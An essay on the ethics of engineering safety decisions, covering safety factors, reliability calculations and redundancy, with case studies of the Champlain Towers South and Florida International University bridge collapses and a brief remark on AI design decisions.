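# The ethics of safety decisions in engineering design, and whether their reasoning carries over to AI

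## Why ordinary design decisions are ethical decisions

Engineers who design bridges, cars or chemical plants decide how strong each part must be, whether it needs a backup, and how much danger may remain. They make most of these decisions routinely, using calculations, published standards and experience, and seldom describe them as moral choices. Whitbeck recounts in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* that engineering societies have written codes of ethics since the early twentieth century, and that philosophers joined them at the end of the 1970s.

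A road bridge may depend on a single steel member whose load nothing else could carry if it broke. The designer can add a second load path, another route by which the structure carries its load to the ground, but the extra steel costs money, adds weight and takes time to fabricate. The bridge will very likely stand for its whole working life without it. But if the designer leaves it out and the member cracks, people on the bridge may be injured or killed because of a choice they never knew about.

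A design decision is safety-relevant if it changes how likely a thing is to injure people, or how badly, when they build it, use it or happen to be near it. Leaving out a second load path is such a decision even if nobody discussed including one.

Van Gorp and Van de Poel (2008), in *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, call an issue ethical if moral values are at stake, and they count safety among those values. A collapse can kill, so on their view any decision that changes the chance of collapse is ethically relevant. This test is broad enough to include many trivial choices. The choice of load path matters more than most because it benefits the client financially but puts strangers at risk. Whitbeck contrasts engineers with physicians, whose duty is to a patient and whose relationship with that patient is part of the treatment. Engineers will never meet most of the people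 whose safety they must put first, so those people cannot ask questions or refuse.

The decision also lasts, since a driver can slow down on an icy bridge deck but cannot install a missing girder. Devon and Van de Poel (2004) argue in *Design Ethics* that the most important decisions in a product's life, from the extraction of its materials to its disposal, are made during design. Small effects also add up when a product is widely used. Van Gorp and Van de Poel give the example of printers that print on both sides of the paper by default, which makes little difference for one machine but an enormous difference across all of them. The same is true of a slightly weaker bracket in a car that sells by the million.

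A designer who leaves out the second path might defend the choice by its expected results (the money will prevent more injuries elsewhere), by a rule (the design meets the standard), or by character (a careful engineer would have done the same). Any of these may be a good defence, but all are moral arguments, which a strength calculation cannot supply. Whitbeck compares moral problems to design problems, which rarely have one correct solution but do have some plainly wrong ones, and in which a better idea can satisfy several demands at once. The designer is therefore not limited to choosing between safety and economy. A different layout might give the bridge its second path for very little extra steel.

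### Safe against what?

In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) finds general agreement that designers must make things that are safe in future use, but much less clarity about how far that duty goes. He divides the problem into two questions: what a thing should be safe against, and what it means to be safe against something.

It is settled that a product should not kill or injure people when they use it as the designer intended. Hansson leaves open whether the designer's duty also covers foreseeable uses that nobody intended, attacks by criminals or terrorists, slow damage to health, and damage to the environment. When a bridge collapses, for example, we hold its engineers responsible. But people also climb the arches, dive into the water, throw objects onto ships and vehicles below, commit crimes in the dark spaces underneath, and jump to kill themselves. Traditionally, most of this has not been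 the bridge designer's concern.

Hansson sets out arguments for and against a wide duty. One reason for it is that designers can often solve problems that later users have almost no means of solving. Against it, nobody can predict every use and misuse of a product, and it seems unfair to hold designers responsible for what they had no means to foresee. This second argument does not support the customary line, because suicide from a high bridge is foreseeable. Anyone who wants to exclude it from the designer's responsibilities needs another reason, such as the cost of barriers or the view that preventing it is someone else's job.

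Practising engineers face this question in small, specific decisions. Van Gorp and Van de Poel describe the design of an arched bridge over a canal in Amsterdam. The Dutch building decree and the steel and concrete bridge standards it refers to settled most questions about strength but did not cover misuse. The arches were shallow enough for people to walk up, and the design engineers had to decide for themselves whether to do anything about it.

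According to Whitbeck, experience with accidents has widened the range of consequences that a responsible engineer should foresee. Car designers now accept reducing injuries in collisions as part of their job, even though nobody intends cars to collide. Designers must also think about common misuse, such as children playing house in clothes dryers, and about maintenance that a design makes people likely to do badly. Maintenance crews' time-saving shortcuts caused the cracks that led to the crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in 1979. Other hazards arise when products that were not designed with each other in mind interact. Whitbeck tells of a hospital patient connected to two electrical devices that were plugged into different walls. A janitor in the next room plugged in a vacuum cleaner with a near short circuit, current flowed through the ground wire, and the patient died.

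Whitbeck warns that trying to prevent every harmful misuse may be self-defeating, because a precaution can also block uses that would do more for health and safety than the precaution itself.

### Four principles of safe design

Hansson approached his second question by looking at engineering practice. He knew of no fully general account of safe design, so he chose four principles that engineers use in many fields.

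Inherently safe design means removing a hazard instead of containing it. A builder can use flammable material and keep the temperature low, or use fireproof material. The principle favours the fireproof material because it doesn't need a cooling system, which could fail and allow a fire to start.

A safety margin is the difference between what a system can bear and what engineers expect it to bear. A safety factor expresses that margin as a ratio. If engineers design a bridge with a safety factor of 2, they calculate that it should hold twice the greatest load it will carry in practice.

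Hansson uses "negative feedback" to mean a mechanism that shuts a system down automatically when a device fails or the operator loses control. A classic example is the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep.

Multiple independent safety barriers are protections arranged in a chain so that if the first fails, the second is still intact. They are independent if the failure of one does not change how likely another is to fail. The Swedish plan for nuclear waste, for example, puts the waste in a copper canister, surrounds the canister with bentonite clay, and places both deep in rock chosen to keep any leak away from the surface.

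The principles are not interchangeable. Suppose the bridge designer has spare steel. Making the single member twice as strong raises the safety factor and protects against a heavier load than expected. Using the same steel for a second load path may protect the bridge if the first member fails for any reason. Which is better depends on what the designer fears and how much the designer knows. Hansson does not claim that the four principles are a complete list. He also mentions operator training, maintenance and incident reporting, but these mostly come after the design is finished.

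### Risk and uncertainty

Hansson rejects the definition of a safe design as one with a low estimated risk, though reducing risk is an obvious candidate for what the four principles have in common. Engineers estimate risk through probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the events that lead to harmful outcomes to estimate how likely those outcomes are. Hansson's objection depends on a distinction from decision theory between risk, which is lack of knowledge with usable probabilities, and uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge without them. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, while someone choosing between two dinner parties faces uncertainty. Uncertainty also includes cases in which we do not even know what the possible outcomes are.

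Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty. When we treat one as a matter of risk, we are choosing to simplify it. The simplification is harmless for some components, because engineers have seen many of them fail and know the failure rate fairly well, though they may doubt whether that rate applies in a new setting. For other hazards, engineers have little evidence. Drivers have responded to better brakes by driving faster or braking later, for example, and testing the brakes could not have shown how large that effect would be. The probability of failure in new materials and complex new software is also hard to estimate, and there may be types of failure that nobody has thought of.

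Some decision theorists would reject this distinction between risk and uncertainty. On the subjective view of probability, a person can always attach a number to a belief, for instance by asking at what odds they would bet on it, so uncertainty is just risk with less reliable numbers. That may be right about belief, but it gives an engineer little help. Someone can write down "one in a million" for an unknown way of failing, but no record of failures supports the figure, and once it enters a calculation it looks exactly like the figures that have one.

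The distinction matters morally because a danger can kill people even when no one can estimate its probability. A designer who attends only to the measurable hazards leaves users exposed to the rest. Safety factors and barriers help with both kinds, so Hansson thinks probability estimates cannot replace them. A safety factor offers some protection even against mistakes in the designer's theory, and Hansson would keep the lifeboats on a ship that analysts had calculated to be practically unsinkable. The distinction can also help engineers choose between designs. If two options have the same estimated danger but engineers have decades of experience with only one, the possible harm from the familiar option falls within a narrower range.

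### Whether engineers see these choices as ethical

Researchers who have observed engineers at work have found much concern for safety and very little talk of ethics. For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) spent five months with people developing an industrial robot in Denmark. "If you want to look at ethics, you won't find it here," a robotics engineer told her. He considered a machine ethical if it met the safety regulations and had its CE mark (the European sign of conformity). A software engineer said of safety problems, "we have to change it. And we do." After Sorenson told the engineers stories about the consequences of such machines, they could point to ethical issues in their own projects, but they said either that these were not theirs to deal with or that the design plan, the hierarchy or the customer left them no room to act.

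In *Ethics as a rare bird* (2019), Lee, Gans and colleagues set out to study how members of a university engineering laboratory make ethical decisions. One of them observed the laboratory of about 70 people for three months and recorded 19 activities, from chance conversations to research seminars. People there talked freely about their work, but engineering ethics never came up. The researchers then turned to structured interviews and a group discussion. The members were not indifferent to the subject, but they gave vague answers and tended to pass ethical responsibility to others.

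Both studies are small, and one took place in a research laboratory where much of the work is far from any product. They show that engineers rarely use the word "ethics", but not that their decisions lacked ethical content. The Danish software engineer was plainly making ethical decisions in the same sense as in the bridge example.

Van Gorp and Van de Poel explain how engineers can do this without noticing. They borrow a distinction from Vincenti, a historian of engineering. In normal design, a device works the same way and has the same basic arrangement as earlier designs. In radical design, at least one of these is new or undecided. Normal design has what they call a regulative framework, which consists of laws, technical standards, and certifying bodies' interpretations of them. Legislators and standards committees have already made many of the moral judgements, so an engineer who follows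 the framework acts on those judgements, knowingly or not.

The robotics engineer with his CE mark was relying on other people's ethical work, which is mostly sensible, but that work has gaps. European rules required engineers designing pipes and pressure vessels for chemical plants to carry out a risk analysis, but did not define which accidents to consider. The engineers usually took their scenarios from company standards, and otherwise asked the customer or the certifying body. 4TU, in its summary of the doctoral project behind these case studies, adds that parts of the frameworks are inconsistent and that it is unclear whether everyone affected accepts them.

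In radical design the gaps are much larger. A team at Delft University of Technology set out to design a family car of at most 400 kilograms, when the usual European family car weighed about 1,200. People in a light car fare worse in a collision with a heavier one. The team could not do well in the standard European crash tests at that weight, decided that the tests favoured heavy cars, and rejected them. It worked from its own norms, one of which was that the driver should feel a little vulnerable. Another group, more than half of them trained in aerospace engineering, designed a composite truck trailer. They took safety to mean that the trailer would not break, and did not consider the cyclists and pedestrians whom a truck can run over when it turns. We cannot tell from four Dutch case studies, two of normal design and two of radical design, how common such oversights are, but they happen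 because some of the old rules stop making sense. For example, standards for metal refer to "the stress in the material", but a composite has different stresses in its different parts.

Van Gorp and Van de Poel also mention a driverless vehicle. Dutch traffic law assumed that every vehicle had a driver. The law's purpose, safe traffic, still applied to the new machine, but many of its detailed rules did not.

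This difficulty is greater with artificial intelligence (AI). The behaviour of a current AI model comes mostly from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, often billions, until the model's outputs fit the data or score well on a chosen measure. The developers choose the data, the measure and the general structure. They do not specify the behaviour part by part, the way a bridge designer specifies each beam, and they usually cannot identify the numbers responsible for a particular answer. Agents are models that take actions such as running programs or sending messages, often many in a row without a person approving each one. What to train a model on and what an agent may do without asking are safety-relevant design decisions in the same sense as the second load path.

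## Safety margins and what they protect against

A safety factor, the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load engineers expect it to bear, applies to one way of failing. A steel rod with a factor of 2 against snapping may stretch permanently at a lower load, or crack after years of repeated loading, so engineers set a separate factor for each. For some purposes they state the margin as a difference instead of a ratio, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

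Builders left safety margins in their structures long before they calculated them. According to *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024), the stone in an ancient Greek temple carried a tenth or a hundredth of the stress that would crush it. The temple's stability depended on its shape, so the old building rules concerned proportions. Numerical safety factors came much later. The earliest use of the term that Hansson could trace is in William Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* of 1858. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

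Early building codes used a single factor for each material and type of loading, and code writers disagreed about its size. Engineers adjusted the numbers over time until society accepted the resulting level of safety. In Teichgräber's example, reinforcing steel in Britain had a factor of 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension because the war had made steel scarce. After the war, engineers thought the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

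Since the 1960s, code writers have replaced the single safety factor with partial factors, one for each kind of load and each material. A designer multiplies each expected load by its factor, divides each material's strength by its factor, and checks that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. This allows a larger reserve against wind, which is hard to predict, than against the building's own weight.

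### Five sources of failure

Standard accounts of structural mechanics, which Hansson summarises, list five things that a safety factor should compensate for:

1. loads higher than foreseen
2. material worse than foreseen
3. an imperfect theory of how the part fails
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human error, for example in the design

Engineers can collect statistics on the first two by breaking hundreds of steel samples and recording wind speeds for decades. These data leave gaps, but more data will narrow them.

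The other three are mistakes in the calculation or in the ideas behind it. If a formula overstates the strength of a certain joint, it does so for every joint of that type, and testing more steel samples will not reveal the fault. Unknown kinds of failure cannot be counted because there are no records of them, and a designer who knew where a human error was would correct it. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could be accurately adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong.

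Structural engineers have made some progress on the third source. They add a "model uncertainty" to their calculations because every model only approximates reality (Vrouwenvelder 2014, *Reliability based structural design*). Vrouwenvelder is less hopeful about human error, and considers a meaningful link between structural calculations and studies of human reliability "still far away". Among unforeseen hazards, he thinks completely unknown phenomena are very rare, and he worries more about hazards that the profession knows of in principle but a designer forgets or underestimates. This makes much of the fourth source a form of the fifth.

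### The reliability index

For the first two sources, engineers can calculate how much protection a margin gives. Suppose a part's strength R and its load S vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures spread around the mean. The part fails when the load exceeds the strength, that is, when R − S falls below zero.

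The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal. Its mean is μR − μS. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is σR² + σS². The variances add even though the quantities are subtracted, because doubt about either one increases the doubt about the difference. The reliability index β counts how many standard deviations lie between the average difference and zero:

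β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Take two beams, each with a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, so that both have a safety factor of 2. The load has a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. The first beam is made of a consistent material whose strength also has a deviation of 20:

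β = 100 / √(400 + 400) = 3.54

This beam has about 2 chances in 10,000 of failing. The second beam's material is less consistent, with a deviation of 40:

β = 100 / √(1,600 + 400) = 2.24

Its chance of failing is about 1.3 in 100, more than 60 times as high.

Code writers can use this reasoning in reverse to obtain partial factors. If the first beam fails, strength and load most likely meet at 150, which is 50 below the mean strength and 50 above the mean load. By convention, designers start from a "characteristic" strength that about 95 per cent of samples exceed, here 167. For load, the simplest version starts from the mean, here 100. Dividing 167 by 150 gives a material factor of 1.11, and dividing 150 by 100 gives a load factor of 1.5. If the second beam fails, strength and load most likely meet at 120, because most of the uncertainty is in the strength. Real codes average such results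 over many typical structures.

Both calculations require measuring strength and load on the same scale, which is much harder for AI.

### What the European target means

The Eurocode for the basis of structural design sets a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target is 4.3 where a failure would have grave consequences and 3.3 where they would be slight. Neither beam above meets the ordinary target. To meet it with the same standard deviations, the first would need a mean strength of about 207 and the second about 270.

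Vrouwenvelder points out that the Eurocode leaves the basis for its safety target partly unexplained. In theory the best target depends on how much extra safety costs, but the Eurocode target is the same whether that cost is high or low. It is also unclear from the code whether the target was based on economics or on protecting life.

Engineers calculate the target probability of collapse, 7 in 100,000 within 50 years, from distributions that they have partly had to assume. Nobody obtained the figure by counting collapses, and checking it that way would require watching hundreds of thousands of similar buildings for half a century. Vrouwenvelder therefore considers it meaningless to interpret these probabilities as frequencies, and treats them as degrees of belief, which engineers can revise after an inspection.

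The true failure rate could be higher because the calculation leaves out gross human error. It could also be lower, since designers usually check one structural element at a time and a building may survive the loss of an element. Teichgräber adds that designs made with partial factors meet the target only on average, so some structures are safer than the target and others less safe.

The index is still useful for comparison. An engineer who makes the same assumptions about both beams can be confident that the second needs more material, even if neither probability is accurate.

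### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

The two beams also show why many engineers would like to design from probabilities directly. If both beams use the same safety factor, either the second is too weak or the first contains unnecessary steel. That waste is significant across an industry. Teichgräber cites an estimate that construction in the European Union uses 1,200 to 1,400 million tons of material a year, about 3 tons per inhabitant. He wants codes that bring structures closer to the same level of safety and use less material without lowering overall reliability.

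Vrouwenvelder sets out the economic version of this argument. In the simplest case, the designer tries to minimize the sum of the building cost and the expected loss, which is the probability of failure multiplied by what a failure would cost. Where lives are at stake, the designer includes a monetary value for them in the cost of failure. Strengthening the structure is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Past that point, extra steel still makes the building a little safer, but the same money could probably protect more people elsewhere, and producing the steel harms the environment.

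The main technical objection is that the result depends on the tails of the distribution, where the least is known. Failures usually occur when an unusually weak part meets an unusually heavy load, and engineers have few measurements of either. Hansson describes a problem that Ditlevsen (1994) called distribution arbitrariness. Test data are often too sparse to show which of several mathematical curves a material follows, and these curves nearly coincide in the middle but separate in the tails.

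The table shows how much this can matter for the second beam's material, using three common curves that all have a mean strength of 200 and a standard deviation of 40.

| Assumed curve | Chance that strength is below 180 | Chance that strength is below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31% | 62 in 10,000 |
| Gamma | 33% | 12 in 10,000 |
| Lognormal | 33% | 3 in 10,000 |

An engineer with a few dozen samples could not use the first column to tell these curves apart. The values in the second column, which matter for safety, differ by a factor of about 18 between the top and bottom rows. Published model codes help engineers agree on one curve for each material, which makes their results comparable, but the agreed curve may still be wrong.

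Hansson quotes Zhu, who wrote in 1993 that reliability-based design was in theory much more reasonable than safety factors for composite aircraft structures. Zhu still expected safety factors to dominate for some time because engineers lacked the statistics. Collecting more data on loads and materials would weaken that reason for using safety factors, but it would do little about unknown ways of failing or mistakes in design.

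In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers should use both probabilistic design and safety factors. They consider probabilistic risk assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. In most applications, however, too much is uncertain for it to yield an objective probability of failure. They regard safety factors as indispensable against dangers that have no usable probability estimates, as Hansson had argued in 2006.

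This is persuasive as far as it goes, and code writers already combine the two by deriving partial factors at least partly from a target β. But a factor derived only from the known variation in loads and materials includes no deliberate allowance for the other three sources of failure. The old factor of 2 may have been wasteful, but some of the apparent waste was protection against mistakes. Code writers who remove that protection need to replace it. Vrouwenvelder names two replacements: quality assurance, meaning systematic checks on design and construction, and robustness, the ability of a structure to suffer local damage without collapsing entirely.

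Teichgräber examines "hidden safeties", reserves that come from a code's standard models rather than its stated factors. If a simple wind model overstates the wind, every building designed with it is stronger than the stated factor indicates. An engineer who switches to a more accurate model removes that reserve, perhaps without realising that anyone was relying on it.

### Champlain Towers South

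Champlain Towers South was a 12-storey block of 136 flats in Surfside, Florida. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 24 June 2021, the middle and east parts of the 40-year-old building collapsed, killing 98 people. There had been no storm or explosion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began investigating within days. In technical findings released in June 2026, NIST (2026) concluded that the building's margins against failure had been "too narrow from the start".

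The collapse began in the pool deck, a concrete slab at street level that rested on columns in the garage below. When the load on such a slab is too great, the concrete cracks diagonally around a column until the column appears to punch through it, a failure engineers call punching shear.

NIST hired a structural design firm to check the original design against the codes of the time. In some places the design provided less than half the strength the codes required. NIST also found some limitations in the codes themselves.

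The builders then weakened the deck further by departing from the drawings. Steel bars near the top of a slab help it resist bending over a column, and they work best close to the surface. The drawings showed three-quarters of an inch of concrete above the bars, but investigators generally measured about 2 inches. At least a quarter of the bars near each column should have passed directly over it. At one connection that meant four bars in each direction, but there were only two. Bars near the columns were also about 20 to 40 per cent further apart than the drawings specified.

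Later changes reduced the margin again. The deck carried large planters that were not on the drawings. In 1996 and 1997 the condominium association repaired the deck because it was cracking and leaking and its steel was corroding. Workers removed most of the old tiles but laid new paving on a bed of sand, which added weight to a structure that was already too weak. Leaks and rust stains continued after the repair.

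NIST found no event that set off the collapse in 2021. It thinks corrosion most likely used up what remained of the margin, leaving none when the first connections failed. The evidence for corrosion is partly indirect, because investigators recovered few pieces of steel from the most critical connections, but they found moderate to heavy corrosion in nearby pieces. They also had full-scale replicas of the connections built, some with deliberately corroded steel, and loaded them until they broke. These tests showed that moderate corrosion could reduce a connection's strength significantly.

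NIST reconstructed the most likely sequence from these tests, computer models, photographs and interviews:

- **Early June 2021:** One connection between the deck and a garage column failed. A planter wall near it cracked, and a gate jammed because one side had dropped by less than half an inch.
- **Mid-June:** A second connection failed. The gate jammed again, this time with a drop of about an inch, and water began to run down all four sides of a garage column.
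- **The following week:** The slab had probably sunk by an inch or two at the failed connections but did not fall, because the surrounding slab passed the load to neighbouring columns. Those connections were also too weak.
- **24 June:** The failure spread across the deck, which came off its supporting wall at the south edge and tore away from the tower at the north. As it tore away, it damaged two joints, each under a column that carried 13 storeys. The joints held for several minutes and then crushed. The middle of the tower fell and brought down the east part.

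The investigators cannot establish the exact path across the deck and accept that small variations in it would fit the evidence equally well. They judged that sinkholes, a roof repair in progress and vibrations from building work next door had most probably not contributed significantly.

Golden (2026), in *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks*, described the June findings as a final report, but by early December 2026 NIST had not published the final report, with its full analysis and recommendations. The agenda in NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee Meeting Fall 2026* (2026) included a September update on the investigation's progress.

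The building had problems from nearly all five sources on the list. The planters and paving were unforeseen loads, the steel corroded more than foreseen, and the codes of the day had limitations. Above all, people made mistakes in design and construction. A reliability calculation that assumed the building complied with the code would have revealed none of those mistakes. The residents could not have seen that the margin was missing either. A building with almost no reserve can look the same as one with plenty, and 40 years without a collapse must have seemed like good evidence that this one was safe.

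This supports Doorn and Hansson on the limits of probabilities, but it does not show that larger safety factors are the solution. To make up for a design with less than half the required strength, the codes would have had to more than double the requirement for every building, including those whose designers made no such mistake. Independent checks of the drawings, and of the steel before the concrete was poured, would have cost far less. In an earlier update, NIST (2025) reported an apparent lack of quality control and no surviving records that it could find from the original construction. It also raised the possibility that mandatory inspections make builders less careful, because they assume someone else will catch their errors.

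A stronger pool deck could have saved the people in the tower, but NIST concluded that stopping the failure at the edge of the deck would also have prevented the disaster. The failure spread because the joints there were too weak and had too little steel to survive the deck tearing away.

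## Redundancy in bridges and buildings

Redundancy means having more than one element that can perform a function, so that the function continues if one element fails. The pool deck at Champlain Towers South had several load paths but little redundancy, because its connections were too weak to carry the extra load for long if one of them failed.

### How load moves when a member fails

If a weight of 100 tonnes hangs from two identical steel bars side by side, each bar carries 50. (If one were stiffer it would carry more, because both have to stretch by the same amount.) Suppose each bar can hold 75 tonnes, a safety factor of 1.5 on its share. If one breaks, the other has to hold all 100 and breaks as well. The second bar protects against the loss of the first only if it can hold at least 100 tonnes by itself. In practice it needs to be stronger still, because when the first bar snaps, the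 weight drops slightly and jerks the second.

The outcome also depends on ductility, the ability of a material to stretch a long way without breaking. Suppose one of the 75-tonne bars is weaker than its designer thought and starts to give way at 40 tonnes. If it is ductile, it stretches but keeps holding 40 tonnes, and the sound bar takes the other 60, which is within its strength. If it is brittle, it snaps and the sound bar has to take all 100, which is more than it can hold.

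Beck (2020), in *Optimal Design of Redundant Structural Systems*, calculated reliability indices for a pair of bars under a varying load, which show how much ductility and spare strength matter. In one design, each bar could hold about 11 per cent more than the average load by itself. If the bars were brittle and one failed, the other had a 37 per cent chance of failing too. With ductile bars, the chance was about 2 in 10,000. With stronger brittle bars, each able to hold 46 per cent more than the average load, it was 8 per cent. These figures leave out the jerk when a bar fails, which Beck models separately as a 30 per cent increase in load. They also assume that the bar itself gives way, not its end connection; if the connection breaks, even a ductile bar holds nothing.

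Both bars in these examples carry load from the start, which is called active redundancy. In standby redundancy, the second bar hangs slack and takes up load only if the first fails, like the safety chain between a car and a trailer. Daily use does not wear out or test a standby element, so a fault can stay hidden until the element is needed. Many structures combine the two, with members that share the load and keep some strength in reserve.

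### A 5 per cent correction

American bridge designers follow a specification published by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). For every member, it requires that

Σ ηγQ ≤ φR

Q is the effect of one load on the member, such as the force from the bridge's own weight, and γ is the load factor that increases it. Σ means the designer adds up the results for all the loads. R is the member's calculated strength, and φ is a resistance factor, at most 1, that reduces it. γ and φ are partial factors like those in European codes. The multiplier η allows for redundancy, among other things. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists its values for redundancy as at least 1.05 for a nonredundant member, 1.00 for conventional redundancy and at least 0.95 for exceptional redundancy.

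A concrete joint might carry 60 tonnes from the bridge's own weight and 40 from pedestrians. The load factors are 1.25 for weight and 1.75 for pedestrians, so the factored load is 75 + 70 = 145 tonnes. The resistance factor is 0.9.

| Redundancy | η | Load after all factors | Strength the joint needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 0.95 | 138 tonnes | 153 tonnes |
| Conventional | 1.00 | 145 tonnes | 161 tonnes |
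| None | 1.05 | 152 tonnes | 169 tonnes |

A 5 per cent increase in strength can make a beam much safer. Raising the mean strength of the more consistent beam in the section on safety margins from 200 to 210, with the same spread, cuts its chance of failing from about 20 in 100,000 to about 5 in 100,000. The same increase cuts the less consistent beam's chance of failing only from 1.3 in 100 to 0.7 in 100.

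Whether this is enough depends on the consequences of a failure. Losing a member may only close a redundant bridge for repairs, but it may kill everyone on a nonredundant one. If the second outcome is a hundred times worse, cutting its probability to a quarter still leaves people on the nonredundant bridge facing 25 times the expected harm from that member. So choosing 1.05 involves a judgement about how much extra danger the public may bear for a cheaper, lighter or better-looking bridge. The two values are 5 per cent above and below 1, which suggests that code writers chose round numbers, since measurements would be unlikely to come out so neatly. Choosing 0.95 is also a judgement, because it lets the owner use part of the benefit of extra load paths to save material.

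Under the specification, designers should also use several load paths unless they have compelling reasons not to. They cannot use the formula to decide whether a striking appearance is a compelling reason.

### The Florida International University bridge

Florida International University wanted a footbridge over an eight-lane road in Miami. The consultants who drew up the design criteria wrote that selection would be "weighed heavily toward an innovative design". FIGG Bridge Engineers designed a bridge that would look as if cables from a tall mast held it up, but the steel pipes that imitated cables would only reduce vibration. A concrete truss, a framework of diagonal and vertical members between the deck and a canopy, carried the load. Truss bridges are usually made of steel and have two parallel trusses. The NTSB found no other design like this one, which had a single concrete truss down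 the middle, so the whole span would fall if one member failed.

On 15 March 2018, while the bridge was still under construction, its 174-foot main span fell onto cars waiting at a red light. The collapse killed five people in the vehicles and one worker on the bridge, and injured ten others.

FIGG had treated the design as redundant and used a multiplier of 1.00. After the collapse, the firm defended this by pointing to the steel tendons in the deck and the steel rods inside the diagonals. The NTSB agreed that these provided internal redundancy, or redundancy within a member. But the load still had no other path if a whole member or its joint failed. The Federal Highway Administration, which checked the design for the NTSB, concluded that the multiplier should have been at least 1.05.

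The collapse began at the joint between the northernmost diagonal and the deck. The diagonal pushed outward on the joint, and friction and steel bars had to stop it from sliding. The table compares FIGG's figures for this joint with the later check, in kips (thousands of pounds of force). The forces include the load factors.

| | FIGG's design | Check after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Force pushing on the joint | 978 | 1,806 to 1,846 |
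| Strength of the joint | 1,369 | 1,130 |
| Force divided by strength | 0.71 | about 1.6 |

One of FIGG's four computer models gave a force of 1,990 kips at the joint, but the firm designed the joint from a much lower result, and the NTSB could not determine why. FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength, largely because it applied a safety factor in the wrong direction. Designers multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 to be cautious, because the structure normally has to resist that weight. At this joint, weight also helped by pressing the two surfaces together, which increased the friction between them. Multiplying the weight by 1.25 therefore made the joint seem stronger than it was. The Federal Highway Administration recommends a factor of 0.9 when weight adds to a joint's strength in this way.

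The missing 5 per cent is small beside these errors. With a multiplier of 1.05, the force in FIGG's calculation would have risen from 978 to 1,027 kips, still far below the 1,369 that the firm thought the joint could bear. The joint would have passed with no extra steel, although it needed about 60 per cent more strength. The NTSB found that the correct multiplier would not have prevented the collapse. The mistaken belief that the bridge was redundant may have done more harm later, when the joint cracked and FIGG's engineers did not recognise that the only load path was failing.

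Florida required an independent firm to review such an unusual design. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and had to find an outside reviewer when the state objected. Louis Berger offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do it for $61,000 in seven weeks, with no change in scope. Its engineer analysed the finished bridge as a single structure but did not analyse the connections or the stages of construction, and later told investigators that there had not been enough money or time to do so. The firm still certified that the plans met the requirements. It also lacked the state's qualification for complex concrete bridges, although the state's website mistakenly listed it as qualified.

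The deaths could still have been prevented after the concrete began to crack. On 24 February, workers removing the temporary supports heard the concrete crack loudly and found a crack at the joint. The damage got much worse on 10 March, after a crew had moved the span into place over the road and released the tension in the rods inside the diagonal. The cracks grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. The contractor sent FIGG photographs and asked for an immediate response. FIGG replied on 13 March that it did not see a safety issue. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG's engineer of record, the licensed engineer responsible for the design, said the same at a meeting with the contractor, the inspectors, the university and the state.

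FIGG responded by having the rods tightened again. This pressed the joint together, but because the diagonal was angled, it also pushed the joint outward with about 1.6 times as much force. The bridge fell just after the crew had finished tightening the rods. Everyone at the meeting had known about the cracks, but nobody had closed the road. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "everyone shares a piece of this accident", according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

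### Ronan Point and disproportionate collapse

The redundancy multiplier makes a critical member somewhat stronger. British regulators took a different approach after a gas explosion in 1968 at Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in east London. The explosion, on the 18th floor, blew out concrete wall panels that held up the flats above. The joints between the panels were too weak for the structure to bridge the gap, so the floors above fell. Their weight brought down one corner of the building all the way to the ground, killing four people.

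The explosion was fairly small, but the damage spread far enough to alarm engineers. In 1970 the government changed the building regulations for England and Wales so that new buildings of five or more storeys had to resist what engineers now call disproportionate collapse, meaning damage far out of proportion to its cause. Designers can tie the floors and walls together. They can also remove one column or section of wall from the calculation and check that the damage stays local. If the damage would spread, they make that element strong enough to survive a specified blast.

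Designers can apply this test without knowing how likely an explosion is, or even thinking of explosions. A lorry, a fire or a design error could also bring down a column. The Florida bridge would have failed the test, because the span collapses if any of its main diagonals is removed, whatever forces the designer has calculated.

But the cost can be high. Beck points out that such a rule treats the loss of a column as certain, and cites work by Stewart suggesting that protecting every US public building against terrorist attack on that basis may not be cost-effective. Similar work on iconic bridges found that protection against bombs might not be worth the cost if the chance of an attack was below about 1 in 10,000.

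### When a second load path is worth its cost

Beck used the two-bar structure to study this trade-off. Beck calculated how thick each bar should be, with zero allowed, to minimize the cost of material plus the expected cost of failure. The calculation assumes that a collapse without warning costs 100 times as much as the material in a basic version of the structure, and a collapse with warning costs 20 times as much as that material. The structure gives warning when one bar fails and the other holds for a while, which gives people time to leave.

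Each bar also has a fixed chance of failing for reasons outside the strength calculation, such as bad workmanship at its connection. Beck calls this the latent failure probability, and making the bar thicker doesn't reduce it. If it is 1 in 1,000, a structure with one bar will fail at least that often. With two bars, these failures bring down the structure in only 1 case in a million, provided that they are independent and the remaining bar can carry the load if one fails. A designer who wants a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs two bars. If a higher probability is acceptable, one thick bar may do as well as two thinner ones.

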